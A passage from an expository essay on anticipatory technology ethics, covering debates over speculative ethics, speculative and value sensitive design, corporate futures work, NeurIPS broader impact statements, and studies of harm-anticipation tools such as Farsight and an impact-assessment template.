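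In 2023, teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, at best about half the speed of conversation. The 2020 forecast was therefore too optimistic, but the idea behind it was less far-fetched than Nordmann suggested. Nordmann's argument that no existing trend led from spelling devices to the communication of thoughts has held up better, because the implants decode attempts to speak rather than thoughts in general.

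Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so attention to improbable futures leaves less for present problems. He adds that people have no good standard for judging a radically different future. An appeal to fixed human nature is doubtful because people have always changed, and today's standards may not apply by then. Judging on behalf of future people is paternalistic, but leaving everything to them means giving up on judgement. Nordmann would rather ask why anyone should now accept a particular promise about technology.

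This last objection seems too strong. It would also make it hard to say that a flooded coast would be bad for people in 2100. Yet Nordmann presents the response to global warming as a better example of looking ahead, because people first checked whether the warming was real. That is a good reason to demand evidence for the "if", but it doesn't show that distant futures are impossible to judge.

Two years later, Nordmann and Rip (2009) gave examples in *Mind the gap revisited* of what they thought ethicists were neglecting. Ethicists were worrying about devices that could read thoughts but gave little attention to deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities. They also gave little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

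Nordmann and Rip also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it. A philosopher who worries in public about mind-reading machines makes them sound more likely, which helps their promoters. But Nordmann and Rip accepted that ethics requires some speculation, since philosophers have always used hypothetical cases. They asked for less speculation and more "reality checks", where somebody examines whether a promise is plausible before others debate its consequences.

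### Is speculation worth the attention?

Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, argued that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. An unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. For example, a 1 per cent chance of harming 100,000 people gives an expected 1,000 people harmed, compared with 50 for a 50 per cent chance of harming 100 people.

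The calculation works only if the 1 per cent is a real estimate. For a device that nobody knows how to build, the figure may be little more than a guess, and changing it to 0.01 per cent would reverse the ranking. The reply therefore refutes the rule that ethicists should ignore improbable futures, but it is no reason to skip the reality check.

Artificial intelligence is a hard case for Nordmann. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that anyone describing the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann considered this an attempt to shift the burden of proof. Bostrom's warning looks sensible in 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That doesn't prove that ethical work on AI in 2007 was useful, because today's systems learn from huge quantities of text, and advice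 written for a different kind of machine may not apply to them.

Grunwald takes a position between the two sides, arguing that speculation has a place in thinking about technology if people make clear how much they know. Grunwald classes it as "explorative philosophy", which can clarify ideas without prescribing action, rather than as applied ethics. On this view, a discussion of thought-reading machines might improve people's understanding of privacy, but a regulator shouldn't base a rule on it. But readers may not notice that such a discussion is labeled exploratory, especially when a newspaper reports it.

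*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to defend speculation in debates about computing. It argues that speculation can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Speculation can have these benefits even if the scenario never comes true. But people need time for the exercise, so Nordmann's worry about scarce attention remains.

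Nordmann and Rip show that some present issues received little attention, but not that speculation was the cause. A philosopher who spends a year on brain implants can't spend that year on hospital monitoring. But a debate about implants might also attract people to medical ethics who would never have read a paper on monitoring. It would be worth measuring how scarce attention is.

Another worry is that predicting a technology makes it seem inevitable. If everyone believes that companies will build it regardless, nobody has much reason to stop them or hold them responsible. Chan and colleagues discuss this objection because their paper forecasts that AI systems will become more "agentic", meaning that they will pursue goals, plan further ahead, act more directly on the world and need fewer instructions about how to do a task. They agree that belief in inevitability is dangerous but argue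 that careful work on harms need not encourage it.

Chan and colleagues' best evidence that people can influence how agentic systems develop is their own forecast. They expect systems to become more agentic because companies and armed forces want an advantage, researchers want prestige and few regulations stand in the way. These causes are human choices and institutions, and people can change some of them, starting with the regulations. But Chan and colleagues also expect current barriers to be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy", which could easily lead a reader to think that resistance is pointless. They say that thoughtful framing can help to avoid this, which is plausible, but they don't test how readers respond.

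### Matching the method to the technology

In *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), Eline de Jong argues that the kind of ethics applied to a technology should depend on how mature the technology is. Outcomes-oriented ethics assesses what a technology might do, as Brey's method does. Meaning-oriented ethics examines the visions, promises and concepts that people attach to a technology, much like the critical-hermeneutic mode.

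De Jong measures maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale of one to nine that began at NASA. At levels 1 to 3, researchers are still working out whether the technology is possible, so ethicists should mainly study its promises. At levels 4 to 6, prototypes exist, and ethicists can reasonably examine possible effects as well. At levels 7 to 9, the technology is close to use or already in use, and its effects should be their main concern. De Jong calls the matching scale "ethics readiness levels", which show how much detailed ethical scrutiny a technology can support, not how ethical it is.

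Quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of matter at very small scales, are the test case. De Jong places quantum computing and quantum communication at levels 1 to 3, and quantum sensing, which makes precise measurements, at the middle or upper levels. These levels imply that ethicists should study the effects of the sensors first. But most of the ethical debate is about the possible effects of computing and communication. Nordmann and Rip found a similar pattern in nanotechnology, where spectacular possibilities received more attention than devices that were nearly ready.

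One important exception is the threat that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects digital communications. Governments began preparing new standards long before anyone had built such a machine. De Jong accepts that a threat this severe may justify looking at outcomes early, if the expectations behind it are realistic. Waiting is also risky because someone can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable computer exists. Ethicists choosing a method therefore need to consider how bad the harm would be and whether people could still prevent it later, as well as how mature the technology is.

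The scale also suits some technologies better than others. A new sensor has to pass through prototypes and trials before anyone can buy it, but an AI model can already be in daily use as a writing assistant, at level 9, when someone discovers that it can also do scientific research. Ethicists would have to assign a level to each use rather than to the model, and its developers may not know all the uses.

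### A horizon that moves

In 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar defended anticipatory ethics for AI by limiting which futures ethicists should consider. Lazar's "technological horizon" is the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about today's AI and society. Within this range, Lazar argues, ethicists should take an ability that existing systems might plausibly acquire, assume that institutions stay roughly as they are, and look for particular dangers and opportunities rather than try to predict how everything will turn out.

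Lazar's main example is the language model agent, an AI system that carries out complex tasks without direct human supervision. In 2025, it was unclear whether such agents would remain unreliable for years, become about as good as people at using a computer, or far surpass them. An ethicist could consider each case without deciding which was most likely. For instance, if capable agents arrived in an economy that a few technology companies already dominated, they would probably give those companies even more power. This is a reasonable answer to Nordmann, because the claim remains conditional and describes a tendency that people could resist.

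Lazar thinks this work is most valuable when a technology is improving quickly, new discoveries can reach users soon, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence them. AI seems to meet these conditions, although scholars disagree about how fast discoveries reach users. A company can add a new model to software that hundreds of millions of people already have, which leaves little time to learn from early mistakes. But a hospital or a court may take years to change how it works, even when the software is available.

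Lazar also argues that anticipation has already worked. Researchers warned early that machine learning could discriminate against minorities, and Lazar credits their warnings with keeping the harm smaller than many had feared. Lazar may be right, but the claim is as hard to check as the observatory engineers' choice of metal, because nobody knows what companies would have done without the warnings.

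The hardest question is whether the horizon includes AI that would rapidly transform almost every part of society. Lazar thinks it probably does, because such systems could arrive within a decade, resemble today's systems and come from the same companies. Someone who expects a new kind of machine, or a very different society by the time it arrives, should conclude the opposite.

By late 2026, AI agents could do software work that takes a skilled person a day. This rules out one of Lazar's three possible futures, the one in which agents stall. An ethicist who in early 2025 planned for years of unreliable agents would have had to start again within two years.

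Lazar considers social structures comparatively stable, at least on a large scale, despite the turmoil of 2025. If he is right, ethicists can revise their assumptions about society less often than their assumptions about what AI can do. Staying within the horizon thus needs the same kind of upkeep that Steinhardt and Jackson found among ocean scientists, but much more often.

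## Whose futures do designers and companies put on show?

Ethicists usually describe possible futures in words, but designers can also make parts of them. Speculative design means making objects, images or stories from an imagined future so that people can discuss it. The designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby popularized it in their book *Speculative Everything* (2013). Design fiction is closely related but relies more on storytelling. It places an invented object in an ordinary setting, where the object might have a price, a warning label and a faulty battery.

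In a typical project, designers choose a trend, make something from a world in which it has continued, show it to people and study their reactions. Lauren Wilcox and colleagues, for example, started from AI software that writes up notes for clinicians. As Mauri and colleagues describe the project, the team told participants about an imaginary assistant that did this and created a fictional consent form. The team didn't have to build the assistant, but a consent form has to specify who is agreeing, to what, and how they can change their minds. A clinician reading it might ask whether a patient's daughter who is in the room should sign too, a question that is easy to overlook when people talk only about saving doctors time.

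The object can also be a document about something that has gone wrong. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of HCI research, quotes a design fiction written as a memo from a US university's ethics board. In the memo, the board is reviewing a study of social media and public health that has already ended. The memo's creators wanted to show how little such boards can do to settle what is ethical.

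Value sensitive design starts from a real project instead. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards as a way to build human values into technology. A team identifies the people a product will affect, including those who will never use it, finds out what they care about and adjusts the design. In one early project, Friedman's group showed live video of a public plaza on a large screen in an office. The office worker was the user, but the video also showed people crossing the plaza, so the researchers asked them about their privacy as well.

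If the note-taking assistant were a real product, a value sensitive design team would interview patients and their families as well as doctors, and might then have the software discard the daughter's voice. Speculative designers have no software to fix, but they can more easily ask whether anyone should record the appointment at all. Mauri and colleagues think value sensitive design stays close to what is feasible now. That seems a fair description of where most of the effort goes, though a team can always advise its client not to build the product. Speculative designers have more freedom, but nobody has to change anything as a result of their work. In the terms of responsible innovation, they may anticipate well without anyone being responsive.

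Value sensitive design and speculative design both involve choosing whose lives to consider. In value sensitive design, designers list the stakeholders, so a colleague can point out who is missing. In speculative design, the choice may be harder to spot, because designers invent the characters in their imagined world and may not notice that those characters all live much as they do.

### How far ahead, and for whom?

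Sanchez and colleagues examined how HCI researchers in general write about the future. They searched 11 journals, conferences and magazines for papers from 2008 to 2023 containing terms such as "the future", "visions" or "tomorrow". This gave them 11,587 papers, too many to read, so they kept only those cited at least 50 times or among the 15 per cent most cited in their year, which left 2,621.

Four researchers then sorted these papers by reading the passages about the future in each introduction, discussion and conclusion. They practised on seven batches of 20 papers and revised their rules after each batch. Their agreement rose from 0.51 in the second batch to 0.75 in the last, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

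They classed 205 papers (8 per cent) as discussing the future comprehensively and 259 (10 per cent) as mentioning it only fleetingly. They excluded the other 2,157 (82 per cent). Many HCI papers study technology that people already use and don't need to discuss the future, so the excluded share doesn't measure how much the field ignores it. Of the 464 papers that did describe a future, more than half did so only in passing, often in a single hopeful sentence about the technology they were presenting.

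The team read the 205 comprehensive papers in full, using a framework it calls SPIN. The coders recorded each paper's epistemic stance, meaning whether it recommended a future, explored several or predicted one. They also recorded its perception of contingency, including its time horizon and how much uncertainty it allowed for. Finally, they recorded the factors it integrated besides technology, such as law or the environment, and the beliefs behind its narrative.

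Even these papers rarely dealt with the distant future. Sanchez and colleagues cite only six that treat the long term in any detail. Others refer vaguely to "the long term", and few mention a definite period such as five years or a decade. Many design fictions simply extrapolated from current technology and habits. In one of the six, Nathan and colleagues explain that the time span matters because people are more likely to notice how a technology interacts with the rest of society after five years than after five months, though even five years is a short time for the planners of an ocean observatory.

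Sanchez and colleagues report a general impression that the narratives often favour Western perspectives, though they did not count how often papers specify whose future they describe. One of their examples of a fleeting mention is from a paper on StickEar, a small device that responds to sound, which its inventors hoped "anyone would carry and use every day". "Anyone" could be a commuter in Singapore or a farmer in Malawi, who would probably want different things from the device and have different chances of getting it repaired.

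The futures people imagine can depend on who is asked. When Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt invited Black young adults to imagine future technologies, the participants found it difficult to imagine a world without racism, and even their utopian ideas included it.

The impression of a Western bias is plausible, but it comes from highly cited papers, which may be more Western than the field as a whole. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative. Coders could count how many of the 205 papers name a place or a group of people.

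### The future according to Sal

The most influential vision in HCI came from a corporate laboratory. In 1991 Mark Weiser of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) published an article in *Scientific American* about "ubiquitous computing", in which many small computers would be part of people's everyday surroundings. He illustrated it with a day in the life of Sal, who works in Silicon Valley. Sal and a colleague, Joe, share a "virtual office" in which each can see the other's location and miniature versions of the other's screens. Weiser presents this as companionable, but it would be less so if Joe were Sal's manager and she couldn't switch it off.

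Genevieve Bell and Paul Dourish later found that 51 of the 108 papers at the main conference on the subject between 2001 and 2004 described a near future. They argued that Weiser's vision reproduced the ideals of middle-class Americans. They also thought that always placing the technology slightly in the future allowed researchers to avoid responsibility for the present and to treat practical difficulties as problems of "implementation" for somebody else to solve.

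Kinsley's *Anticipating ubiquitous computing* examines how such visions arise. In the summer of 2008, Kinsley interviewed people in Silicon Valley who worked for PARC and for companies including HP, Intel, Nokia and Fuji Xerox. Kinsley found that the researchers, rather than their employers' marketing departments, wrote the stories about the future.

Kinsley describes two "logics" that made these stories acceptable as research. The first, fabulation, is telling a story with a useful lesson, as Weiser did with Sal. The second, invention, is noticing something new and working out what place it could have in the future, often by building a rough prototype.

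The stories had practical uses. PARC envisioned "harmonious interaction", in which people would use technology effortlessly, and compared it to the Garden of Eden. Bo Begole, who led the work, told Kinsley this was an "umbrella" goal, too vague to tackle directly, so the team divided it into three strategies and then projects, such as using sensors to detect what a person needs. In Steinhardt and Jackson's terms, the team was building a path from the present to a shared expectation. Visions could also be valuable in themselves, because a company can patent a new idea without showing that it would do any good. A researcher at Fuji Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory said this was true even of something "horribly destructive".

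Failed experiments were missing from the public record. A Nokia researcher told Kinsley that nobody could publish a conference paper about one, although the failures were "so telling". If researchers publish only their successes, the future they describe will look closer and more popular than it is.

Prototypes can correct a designer's vision if the designer lets other people try them. The Fuji Xerox researcher had written scenarios about displays and sensors, then gave people rough versions to try and went in a drastically different direction. But to evaluate early sketches, the same researcher preferred people with a lot of design experience to "some random user communities". Experienced critics are good at spotting a clumsy interface, but they are less likely to point out that a product assumes its users live as they do.

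Kinsley quotes only five people, all in research laboratories. Their accounts are good evidence of how researchers justified their stories, but they don't show how much the stories influenced what companies eventually sold.

### A deck of cards for the sales team

A decade later, in *Anticipation for Grand Challenges*, Tekogul and Teixeira (2023) used ethnography to study how designers at the American research centre of a large multinational conglomerate worked on the company's futures. Tekogul spent several months there in 2019 and followed the team remotely for another 18 months during the pandemic. The pair drew on 11 interviews.

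Since 2016 the team had run a yearly project called "Prospection". Its members collected "signals", small signs of change from news articles, industry reports and their own lives. The team's principal social scientist grouped the signals by topic, such as finance or mortality, and wrote a short story about each possible future. The project usually produced a deck of 25 to 28 cards, each with a picture on the front and a story and related trends on the back.

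The company paid for this because competitors were selling similar technology for less, and it wanted to become a long-term partner that solved customers' problems. The cards were meant to help its business units imagine new possibilities and to start conversations with customers.

The early decks hinted at harmful consequences, but the cheerful drawings disguised them, and some colleagues took the pictures as predictions. In 2019 the team added "dark cards" on climate cataclysm, widening inequality and the use of data as a weapon. The next year it replaced the deck with a mural of utopian and dystopian versions of a "smart city". Team members said the dystopia didn't look very different from the present.

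The 2021 edition, made for the company's salespeople, included a workbook with exercises on what their customers might hope for or worry about. This brought the team's questions to people who talk to customers every day, but it probably also favoured worries that the company could address by selling something. In Tekogul and Teixeira's account, the outsiders who took part in these projects were mainly customers. Customers can include a transport company, but usually not the passengers whose movements its sensors record.

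The designers also struggled to get colleagues to use their methods. When one business unit wanted a lasting partnership with a customer, the designers offered to study how energy use might change. But the unit considered first talks with a customer too delicate for newcomers and big visions too abstract to sell. The designers had more success when the customer was a public body that ran a European country's railways. A shared vision of the future of rail helped align the company's own departments. Railways last for decades, which gives everyone a reason to look far ahead, and these business units already trusted the designers, but two cases aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

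The meaning of a corporate vision can depend on who sees it. Tekogul and Teixeira describe *The Selfish Ledger*, a video that Nick Foster and David Murphy wrote for internal use at Google. Its narrator describes a ledger that collects a person's data and nudges them towards a goal. Inside the company, the video could serve as a provocation. After it leaked in 2018, one critic argued that speculation by a company like Google was a taunting display of power, because Google might be able to build such a ledger.

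Richmond Wong and Vera Khovanskaya are more hopeful, arguing that because companies already use concept videos to promote their plans, critical researchers can use the same familiar form to raise questions about values and politics. This could work if the audience includes someone with the authority to change a product, though the public would still find out only through a leak.

### When the future resembles its makers

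Critics have long called speculative design elitist, and the remark about the dystopian mural suggests why. In 2014 the Brazilian designers Luiza Prado and Pedro Oliveira criticised *Republic of Salivation*, a British project about a future in which a government rations food during a shortage. They objected that this was not a future at all, because people in other parts of the world already lived with such conditions.

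Feminist designers have responded by examining how people run the exercise. Korsmeyer, Light and Grocott (2022), in *Understanding feminist anticipation through 'back-talk'*, argue that present inequalities limit which futures people can imagine together. They tell three first-person stories about co-design workshops, where designers and participants create things together. "Back-talk" is their term for what people learn when the workshop materials expose an assumption. Suppose a workshop on parental leave uses cards labelled "mother" and "father", and a participant whose grandmother raised her can't find a card that fits. The facilitator learns that the cards assume children are raised by their parents, which like-minded colleagues might have missed when checking them.

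This could be especially useful to governments, since the public sector increasingly uses such workshops, according to Korsmeyer's (2022) thesis on feminist co-design. But the participant has to feel able to say that the card is missing, and the facilitator has to be willing to change the exercise. First-person stories can show how this happens in practice, but not whether the resulting plans are fairer than those from an ordinary workshop.

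Another response is to start with the past. *History-grounded Design Speculation as a Method for AI Impact Anticipation* (Lupetti, van der Maden and colleagues, 2025) describes a week-long summer school on phrenology, the belief that the shape of the skull reveals character, and on Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian physician who claimed he could recognise born criminals by their physical features. Lupetti, Murray-Rust and colleagues report that students did short exercises with AI, built physical prototypes and visited Lombroso's museum.

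In 2016 two researchers in Shanghai made a claim like Lombroso's, that software could distinguish convicted criminals from other people by photographs of their faces. Students who know about Lombroso don't have to imagine how such a claim could mislead a court, because they can study the history. Lupetti and colleagues conclude that history can deepen people's understanding of present dilemmas about AI, but that designers need better methods for using it.

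One difficulty is choosing the precedent. Police forces adopted fingerprinting around 1900, also to identify criminals by their bodies, and they still use it. A workshop that began with fingerprints might produce a much more favourable view of face recognition than one that began with skulls. Designers can reduce this problem by using both, but they would still have to decide which one a new system resembles more.

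In 2020 Wong, Khovanskaya and colleagues proposed "infrastructural speculations", which shift attention from the invented object to everything that would have to exist around it. For Sal's office, this would mean asking about the law on tracking employees, the electricity supply, the people who replace the batteries, and what happens when the manufacturer goes out of business. These questions suit Weiser's story because it leaves out many of the people who would keep such an office running.

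This approach makes it harder to leave out whole groups by accident, but it doesn't require designers to consult those groups. Designers could write a convincing part for a repair technician without meeting one, much as the ocean scientists planned for a hypothetical fisher.

### Do these methods make people think about ethics?

Mauri and colleagues' review provides the most systematic evidence on this. They read 98 papers in full and kept 32 case studies, published between 2014 and 2024, that used speculative methods to discuss the ethics of a technology. Most of these studies were workshops lasting a few hours.

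Each of the 32 projects involved creating a future, but who created it varied. In some, researchers made an object or a story, showed it to participants and later analysed what the participants said. In others, participants made the futures themselves, sometimes building on the researchers' first version. Mauri and colleagues found that the people who made the future often also named the ethical issues. When participants made the future, they usually identified the issues during the activity, rather than researchers finding them later in a transcript.

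Mauri and colleagues suggest that making something may help people see its implications. But researchers who want participants to have more say will probably let them both make things and consider the implications, so the pattern may simply reflect how the researchers planned the workshop. Participation also has limits. In a project on playful technology for animals, people imagined wearable devices that would let animals play chase together, but they couldn't ask the animals whether they wanted them.

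Whether a project presented the future through objects or scenarios also seemed to affect what it found. Projects that used objects most often identified risks, such as loss of privacy or bias. Those that used scenarios more often discussed wider implications, good and bad, or the values of the people involved. Mauri and colleagues explain that an object shows a small part of a future and draws attention to what could go wrong with it, while a story has room for several characters and their conflicts. If so, a team that brings only an object to a workshop may leave with a list of harms and little idea of what participants would have preferred. Mauri and colleagues describe these links as tendencies, since the facilitator and the participants' backgrounds also affect the discussion.

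The review can't show how often the methods succeed, because Mauri and colleagues included only studies that made ethics an explicit aim, and they describe the activities as already successful in prompting ethical discussion. A workshop where participants admired the prototype but didn't discuss ethics would probably not have been included. The review also doesn't compare these projects with a simpler alternative, such as an hour's conversation without props.

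Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving some clinicians the fictional consent form and others a one-page description of the same assistant, then asking both groups what concerned them. Independent judges, including patients, could rate the answers without knowing which group they came from. If a hospital was about to buy a real assistant, the researchers could return a year later to see whether any of those concerns had changed the contract.

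## What happens when researchers and developers are asked to foresee harm?

People at a speculative design workshop can usually say what worries them about a technology, but few of them have any control over it. The researchers who invent it have more control, at least early on. In 2020 the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of "broader impact" covering its ethical aspects and its possible consequences for society, good and bad.

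Authors received little guidance, and some of it was contradictory. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the conference stated in its FAQ that the statement alone could not get a paper rejected, but stated in its call for papers that reviewers could reject work on ethical grounds. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the requirement didn't apply to them. The statement didn't count towards the page limit.

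Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers and found that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words, and about 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 1 per cent of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The other three-quarters of theory papers included a statement, though the conference had told theorists they didn't need to write one.

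The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, and few other teams could have spared anyone to do that.

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author who says a method could help hospitals is presumably describing a benefit, but uses no synonym for "positive".

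Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely, which gives a better idea of what the statements' authors thought was worth mentioning. Efficiency appeared in 30 per cent, bias or fairness in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent and effects on work in 6 per cent. Authors often presented faster or cheaper computing as a benefit without saying who would gain from it. That is a value judgement, though it looks like a technical result. A cheaper method might save electricity or let a small laboratory do research it couldn't otherwise afford, but a few authors noted that it might also make surveillance cheaper.

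In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist on responsible research, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One question was whether authors had discussed any negative effects on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit, and although authors got an extra page, they could fill it with more results. In its 2025 checklist, the conference asked whether authors had discussed both positive and negative impacts, and required those who answered "no" or "not applicable" to explain why.

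### Failures of imagination

While the 2020 papers were still appearing as preprints, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read the statements in 35 of them for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020). They took the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for forecasts that go wrong because the forecaster's picture of the future leaves too much out.

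Some authors treated benefits to companies or governments as benefits to everyone, and anything that might delay a technology's deployment as a harm. Others attributed the danger to malicious users or careless engineers, as if nothing in the research itself could contribute to it. Papers on fairness sometimes didn't mention that a fairness method could itself have bad effects. Better examples included a statement that considered what a method might do to people who earn money by labelling data online.

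Harms are especially easy to miss in general-purpose tools. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention software that developers built to tell whether a product review was favourable, and that others later used to predict suicidal intent. Misreading a product review was a trivial error, so to foresee the harm, the original developers would have had to imagine someone using the software on messages from people who might be suicidal.

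Boyarskaya and colleagues present their diagnosis as a conjecture. The statements can't confirm it, because an author who thinks of a harm and decides not to mention it writes the same text as one who never thought of it. Someone would have to talk to the authors to tell the two cases apart.

### Important, but rarely done

*That's important, but...* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists from ten North American universities, half of them doctoral students or postdocs and half professors. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The team chose people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public, then coded the interviews for common themes.

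All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already seen such consequences from their own research. But none looked for them proactively. They thought about them when a form required it, when a colleague happened to raise a concern, or when something had already gone wrong. One researcher had released a demonstration of a language system without expecting many people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to trip it up, and the researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter.

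Researchers described two main barriers. The first was that they had no method. Several wanted a checklist or a collection of past mistakes, yet none reported using existing tools such as the Envisioning Cards, a deck of prompts based on value sensitive design. Students relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors assumed students had learned to do this in ethics courses. Some researchers relied on the boards that approve studies with human participants, although under US rules those boards are not supposed to consider how the findings might affect society.

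The second barrier was the pressure to publish. Thinking about consequences takes time, and universities hire and promote people mainly for their papers. A full professor said junior faculty didn't have "enough oxygen" to think about these issues. Two researchers who found harmful effects after publication said they had no practical way to add a warning to the paper. They would have had to retract it or write a substantially new one.

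The researchers all said that considering unintended consequences is important, but people rarely tell an interviewer who studies a subject that it is unimportant. Their admission that they seldom act on this view is stronger evidence than their agreement. The sample is also small and North American, and researchers may find it more comfortable to blame the publishing system than to say they weren't interested.

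Industry researchers gave similar accounts. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 people with industry research experience across 12 companies. Sixteen said they started thinking about a paper's impact statement only when the deadline was near. By then the research is usually finished, so writing the statement can change little beyond how researchers describe their work.

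### Warnings beside the prompt

Two research teams have tried to remove the first barrier by giving people a method. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is meant for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, which are plain-language instructions to a language model. These people may be lawyers, teachers or product managers with no training in computing. In an early session with ten of them at Google, six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six said they usually thought about harm while writing a prompt.

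Farsight is a program that runs inside the tool where people write prompts. Each time someone runs a prompt, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a stronger warning if many resemble it. Clicking the warning opens a list of related reports, along with possible uses and harms suggested by a language model. In the full version, the user can also explore a diagram that branches from the application to its uses, from each use to the people it affects, and from those people to the ways it could harm them. Users can edit or delete any suggestion and add their own.

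Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summariser could cause. The researchers then randomly assigned 14 people to each of three aids: Farsight, a lighter version without the diagram, and a document combining Microsoft's guide to modelling harm with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Participants used their assigned aid to consider a program that detects toxic text. Finally, they worked without help on an article summariser.

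| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight without the diagram | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

Both gains were statistically significant and very large relative to the variation between participants (Cohen's d = 1.21 and 1.27). The group with the written guide practiced just as much but didn't improve, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains. However, the team tested only whether each group had changed, not whether the changes differed between groups. The team also writes in the discussion that the full version did better than the lighter one on every measure, which contradicts these figures.

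Participants also listed about four more harms while using either version of Farsight than while using the guide. This result is less impressive because the count included harms that the language model suggested and participants accepted.

A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better, so seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated how likely and how severe the harms were without knowing which aid had produced them. They found no significant difference in quality. But they barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is no better than chance. For example, one participant had suggested that a faulty summary could damage a journalist's reputation. Three people rated the severity of this harm from 1 to 4, and they gave it 1, 3 and 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a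 real difference in quality.

Farsight seemed to change what participants thought about when looking for harms. Before using it, most started with technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started with a person using the software, and more considered people who would never use it. The study took place at one company and measured this straight after a single session, so it can't show whether the change lasted. Some participants also found Farsight upsetting because it showed them harms without suggesting what to do about them. The team later added links to safety resources.

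Farsight's design includes several value judgements. Its warnings depend on resemblance to past news, so they favour harms that journalists have found worth reporting, and a new kind of harm may trigger no warning. Farsight also sorts harms into the five main types in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, one of which is poorer service for some groups. These types are reasonable to look for, but a user who objects that nobody asked the public whether it wanted the product may struggle to choose one.

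Participants also disagreed about whether an app could harm people who didn't use it. One suggested harm of a maths tutoring app was that students without it might feel left behind. Some participants considered this important, while others refused to count it as a harm. The suggestions came from PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. A current model would probably make fewer far-fetched suggestions, but a more capable model can't settle whether those students have been harmed.

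### A template for unfinished research

The other attempt was aimed at researchers, whose work may have no definite use yet. Deng and colleagues designed a Societal Impact Assessment template with the 25 people they had interviewed and 16 experts on impact assessment. The seventh and final version has 16 questions in four sections.

Researchers first describe the project in language that a product manager or company lawyer could follow, then say what they expect people to use it for. Next they list whom it could affect and what good and harm it might do. Finally they decide which risks matter most and plan what to do about them, including how to persuade others to act if they can't act themselves.

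Researchers look for harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and intended use. Considering intended use is a useful corrective to the NeurIPS statements that blamed bad users. For example, a system for monitoring warehouse workers might harm them most when it works as the buyer wanted.

Deng and colleagues tested the template with 15 research interns, mostly doctoral students, at a large US technology company. The interns had a week to complete it for a project they were working on. They spent an average of 81 minutes, though one finished in 25 minutes and two took 150.

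The interns generally liked the template. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 4.07 on average for helping them identify negative effects, and 12 of the 15 said it had convinced them, or further convinced them, that they should consider such effects. One intern had assumed that a project to assist blind people could do no harm, but found some unintended consequences while filling in the template and planned to change the design. They rated it lower, at 3.67, for helping them prepare a response to the harms.

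All 15 interns said they would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed they would use it again. Some found it too long, and an intern specializing in reinforcement learning theory thought most of the questions about impact didn't apply. Another would happily complete it if the team would discuss the answers at a meeting, but was less sure about doing so voluntarily.

The interns found the template helpful, but the study doesn't show whether they found more harms, or more important ones, than they would have by thinking for 81 minutes with a blank sheet of paper. There was no comparison group, and the team didn't analyse the answers because doing so would have revealed details of unpublished research. Deng and colleagues had wanted to test the template on full-time researchers, but some refused because they feared that competitors would learn of their ideas and others because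 they were reluctant to commit the time, which is evidence about the second barrier.

The template's categories also direct researchers' attention. Its list of those a project might affect includes marginalised groups, which makes them harder to forget, but it also includes companies and industries. A researcher could enter both lost profits and lost jobs, and would then have to decide which mattered more. When ranking risks, researchers consider how large, likely and concentrated the harm would be. Using the template can remind them that 1,000 people losing a dollar each is different from one person losing $1,000, but they have to judge for themselves whether one is worse.

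### Ignorance or incentives?

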